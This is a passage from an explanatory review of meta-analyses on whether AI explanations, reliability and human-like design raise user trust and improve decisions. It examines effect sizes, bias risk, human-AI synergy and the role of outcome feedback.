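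Another difficulty is that 30 of the 90 studies, according to Atf and Lewis, used interviews or observation, which do not normally produce a correlation. Yet the confidence interval is about as wide as the usual formula gives for 90 results, and it would be wider with only 60. It is hard to see what figures the interview studies could have contributed.

Surveys and experiments also measure different things, because survey respondents who like a product may rate everything about it highly. Yu's meta-analysis found an average correlation between transparency and trust of 0.47 in correlational studies and 0.25 in experiments. The correlational figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.81, so the difference may be due to chance. The experimental figure is more useful to designers, because they can add an explanation but cannot make people find it clear.

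Atf and Lewis call their result "moderate" in the abstract and weak or low elsewhere. By the usual convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and one of 0.3 is medium, so theirs is about halfway between. Their correlation reflects how much people trusted the systems, whether or not the systems deserved it, so a study in which explanations made people trust a bad system would raise the average. Atf and Lewis also excluded emotional trust, so their result doesn't show whether explanations make people more comfortable.

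### Explanations and better decisions

If explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, people's decisions should improve. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments, taken from nine articles, in which people sorted cases into categories. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) did the same with 14 papers. The last column of the table shows their results, converted to the same scale as the 61 per cent for trust.

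| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Chance that a random person with explanations does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, or no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 66% |
| AI advice with explanations, or no AI | Haag | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 | 63% |
| AI advice with or without explanations | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 52% |
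| AI advice with or without explanations | Haag | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 | 53% |

AI advice with explanations clearly helped people, but nearly all of the benefit seems to have come from the advice itself. The two meta-analyses share some experiments, so the second is only partly independent of the first. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) has since pooled a larger set, and again found small gains from explanations when comparing advice with and without them (7,706 participants).

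Here too, results vary widely around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that in a new study, the true effect of adding explanations could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. Alufaisan and colleagues, whose study is in that sample, tested the same kind of explanation on two tasks. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, they were right 60.0 per cent of the time with explanations and 63.9 per cent without. When they predicted people's incomes, the figures were 73.0 and 70.0 per cent. The largest gain in the sample came from a comparison in which only 15 people saw explanations.

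Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws such as faulty randomisation or missing data had distorted its result. In the 2024 analysis, explanations improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations in low-risk studies, reduced it by 0.02 in studies that raised some concerns, and improved it by 0.38 in high-risk studies. Only the high-risk result was statistically significant. The larger 2026 analysis also found bigger gains in studies at higher risk of bias. Much of the evidence that explanations improve decisions therefore comes from studies at high risk of bias.

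Neither of Haag's analyses found a significant difference between kinds of explanation. In the earlier one, explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI improved accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, those that showed what would have changed its answer by 0.17, and those that gave similar cases by 0.18. The last estimate has an interval from −0.43 to 0.80, so similar cases could be much better or much worse than the other kinds.

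Explanations thus appear to raise trust more than they improve decisions, though the comparison is rough because the trust and accuracy figures come from different sets of studies. This finding fits Bansal and colleagues' results on beer reviews and logic questions, where explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it by a similar amount when the AI was wrong. Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether the effects offset each other in this way or people ignored the explanations.

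### Learning whether the advice was right

People can make better decisions with an AI's advice than alone but still do worse than the AI by itself. Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. In the worked example about hotel reviews, Maya did better with help than alone but worse than the AI, so her synergy was negative.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined 74 studies for synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either does alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. There was synergy where people were more accurate than the AI, but where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Neither explanations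 nor confidence scores produced synergy.

Berger and colleagues suspected that people in these studies had too little chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies showed people the correct answer after they decided (outcome feedback). In their re-analysis, explanations were associated with positive synergy when people got this feedback and negative synergy when they did not.

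| What people received | Synergy (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Explanations and feedback might work together because an explanation gives the AI's reasons for an answer, and feedback lets people learn which reasons tend to accompany mistakes. For example, a trainee who sorts X-rays might notice that the AI is usually wrong when it points to the edge of the image, and stop following it in those cases.

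But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The studies that gave feedback also differed from the rest in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could have produced the better results. The results for explanations with feedback come from only four studies, and their interval includes zero.

One of the four is Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which shows how the comparison could mislead. Its AI was about as accurate as its participants, and synergy is easier to achieve when neither partner is much more accurate than the other. On the beer reviews, people who got explanations and feedback did better than the AI alone or people alone. In a comparison across studies, this result counts in favour of combining explanations with feedback, but people in the same experiment who got feedback and saw only the AI's answer and confidence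 did just as well.

Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time allowing for another difference between the studies, and the direction of the result did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, although four studies leave little room for such adjustments. They also looked at three experiments with published data on every decision. Participants learned to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, but only when they had useful signals to learn from. This is better evidence that people can learn when to rely on an AI, because the data cover the same people from one decision to the next.

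Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. A simple one would give four groups the same AI and the same task, with explanations, feedback, both or neither. If their account is right, explanations should help people who get feedback more than people who do not. Even then, the benefit might be hard to reproduce at work, where people often learn the right answer late or never. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

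### Comparing reliability with explanations

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from 65 articles on what predicts trust in AI. Reliability and human likeness both predicted trust, as did several factors unrelated to how well the AI performs. In *Trust in AI*, a talk about the same work, co-author Hancock (2021) called reliability critical but described the rigorous research on the subject as "threadbare". The meta-analysis excluded studies of patients and of anyone under 18, so its findings may not apply to medical chatbots or homework helpers.

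The table uses Yu's average correlations with trust to compare reliability and explanations directly. "Performance" combines reliability with accuracy, ease of use and how useful people expect the system to be.

| | All studies | Experiments | Correlational studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Performance | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Explaining a system probably doesn't affect trust as much as making it work. One problem with comparing the two is that performance is defined broadly enough to include ease of use, and a system can be easy to use but often wrong.

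More fundamentally, the size of a correlation depends on how much the experimenters changed the system. Comparing an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time with one that is right 85 per cent of the time will produce a small effect on trust, even if people care a great deal about accuracy. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, absurd mistakes lowered trust in a chatbot by about 2.6 points on a seven-point scale. Few experiments with explanations have produced an effect that large. Short experiments also favour explanations in this comparison, because people notice an explanation at once but may need dozens of decisions to notice that a system is slightly more accurate.

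*A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 articles on AI assistants such as chatbots and voice assistants. It found a stronger correlation with trust for performance (0.43) than for human likeness (0.28), whereas Yu found 0.24 for performance and 0.32 for human likeness. Zhang and colleagues drew heavily on statistical models of questionnaire answers, and their figure for performance is closer to Yu's figure for correlational studies. The ranking of features seems to depend on which kinds of study researchers include.

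People's behaviour towards a system may be harder to change than their stated attitudes. In Yu's analysis, performance correlated at 0.28 with trust as an attitude but only 0.14 with trusting behaviour. Attitude and behaviour correlated at 0.26, with a wide interval of 0.04 to 0.48. Kopka and colleagues similarly found weak to moderate links between questionnaire answers and people's willingness to take advice about symptoms.

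Raising trust by making a system more accurate is better than raising it by the same amount with an explanation, because greater accuracy justifies at least some of the extra trust. If an explanation raises trust while accuracy stays the same, the increase helps only people who trusted the system too little before. Kaplan and colleagues write that designers can use their findings to produce higher or lower trust as required. Hancock warned more bluntly that their model could increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

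Yu also found a correlation of −0.38 between trust in AI and how well people performed with it, based on only two articles. In one, Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its wrong suggestions. In the other, people with more trust made more mistakes when classifying things. Yu advises caution, and also cites a study by Kong and colleagues (2023) in which employees who trusted AI more performed better at work. Whether trust helps presumably depends on how often the AI is right and how much its users know, and a pooled correlation doesn't account for either.

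### The user's part in trust

Factors other than design features are the strongest predictors of trust in these analyses. In Yu's analysis, people's general attitude towards technology correlated with trust in AI at 0.65, and social influence, such as the opinions of people around them, at 0.57. Zhang and colleagues put social influence at 0.45, the highest of the seven factors they examined. The findings on social influence are consistent with Henry and colleagues' interviews about the sepsis warning system, in which clinicians' trust came partly from experts' endorsements.

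Pooled results probably overstate how much trust in AI depends on the user. Questions about liking technology and trusting AI overlap in meaning, so people's answers would agree to some extent even if neither attitude influenced the other. This overlap doesn't inflate the results of experiments that add an explanation and then measure trust.

Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) also emphasise the user in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*. They examined 23 studies published between 2011 and 2021 and sorted the influences on trust into three themes. User characteristics appeared in 22 studies, technical and design features in 12, and social and ethical considerations in eight. They conclude that designers should fit a system to its users.

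That advice is sensible, but the counts show what researchers chose to study, not that user characteristics matter most. If 22 studies each found that age had a tiny effect and 12 found that accuracy had a large one, age would still have the higher count. Eight of the 23 studies neither defined trust nor set out a concept of it, so some may have measured different things under the same name. Bach and colleagues also report that people who depended heavily on a system, or had to use it, had no choice but to trust it. This confuses trust with reliance, since people may have to use a system they distrust.

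Bach and colleagues' review also overlaps with earlier ones. Its 23 studies include Glikson and Woolley's review, which is the only source it cites for the finding that immediacy behaviours increase trust in on-screen agents. Counting both reviews as support for that finding would count the same evidence twice.

### Human likeness and emotional trust

Reviews of human-like design reach more favourable conclusions when they include surveys. The four articles on the subject in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, all concluded that patients trust AI more when it has human traits. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results across five studies of human likeness. Four were experiments, and several of these found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. The fifth surveyed people about a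 virtual assistant they already used, and those who found it more human-like also thought it more honest and fair. People may find an assistant human-like because they have come to trust it, which would explain why the link is clearer in surveys, where researchers don't control the design.

In one experiment in that review, warmth produced more trust than competence when a chatbot was human-like, and the reverse was true when it was machine-like. Averaging the two cases would hide both effects, which may be another reason the results are mixed.

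Zhang and colleagues separated human likeness from social presence, the feeling of being with another social being. Social presence correlated with trust at 0.44, and human likeness at 0.28. Two of the healthcare articles likewise attribute patients' trust in human-like systems to social presence. A face or a human voice may therefore matter mainly when it makes people feel that someone is there, and a chatbot could create that feeling without either. But social presence is usually self-reported, so it is open to the same doubts as other questionnaire answers.

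These results would be easier to interpret if researchers had pooled emotional trust separately. Yu grouped questionnaires on cognitive and emotional trust as measures of attitude, and Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for trust of any kind. Yu found that trust had a correlation of 0.70 with a system's perceived ability, 0.27 with its perceived benevolence and 0.20 with its perceived integrity. This suggests that most studies measure something close to a judgement of competence. Feelings may still matter, because a user can feel comfortable with a system without believing that it wishes her well.

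*Talking body*, a study of how people perceive the voices and bodies of artificial agents, describes an experiment in which human likeness increased trust in personal assistants only indirectly. It made people like the assistant more or find it better to work with, and these reactions strengthened emotional or cognitive trust. If this is typical, an analysis that pools emotional and cognitive trust will obscure the two different ways human likeness can increase trust.

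More recent reviewers have begun to treat the two kinds of trust separately. In *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, Banczyk and Dibbern (2026) organised 57 studies into a framework that covers both kinds and the factors that precede them. Their scoping review maps what researchers have studied but doesn't estimate effect sizes. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that trust in AI "is not one thing" but varies between systems, people and situations. The heterogeneity in nearly every pooled result is consistent with this view.

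Aquilino and colleagues found that researchers are much more likely to ask about emotional trust when a system is human-like, so a meta-analysis of emotional trust today would draw on an uneven set of studies. It might pool dozens of results for talking assistants but only two or three for medical decision aids. Researchers could correct this with little extra effort by adding a few questions about comfort to the experiments they already run on explanations and accuracy.
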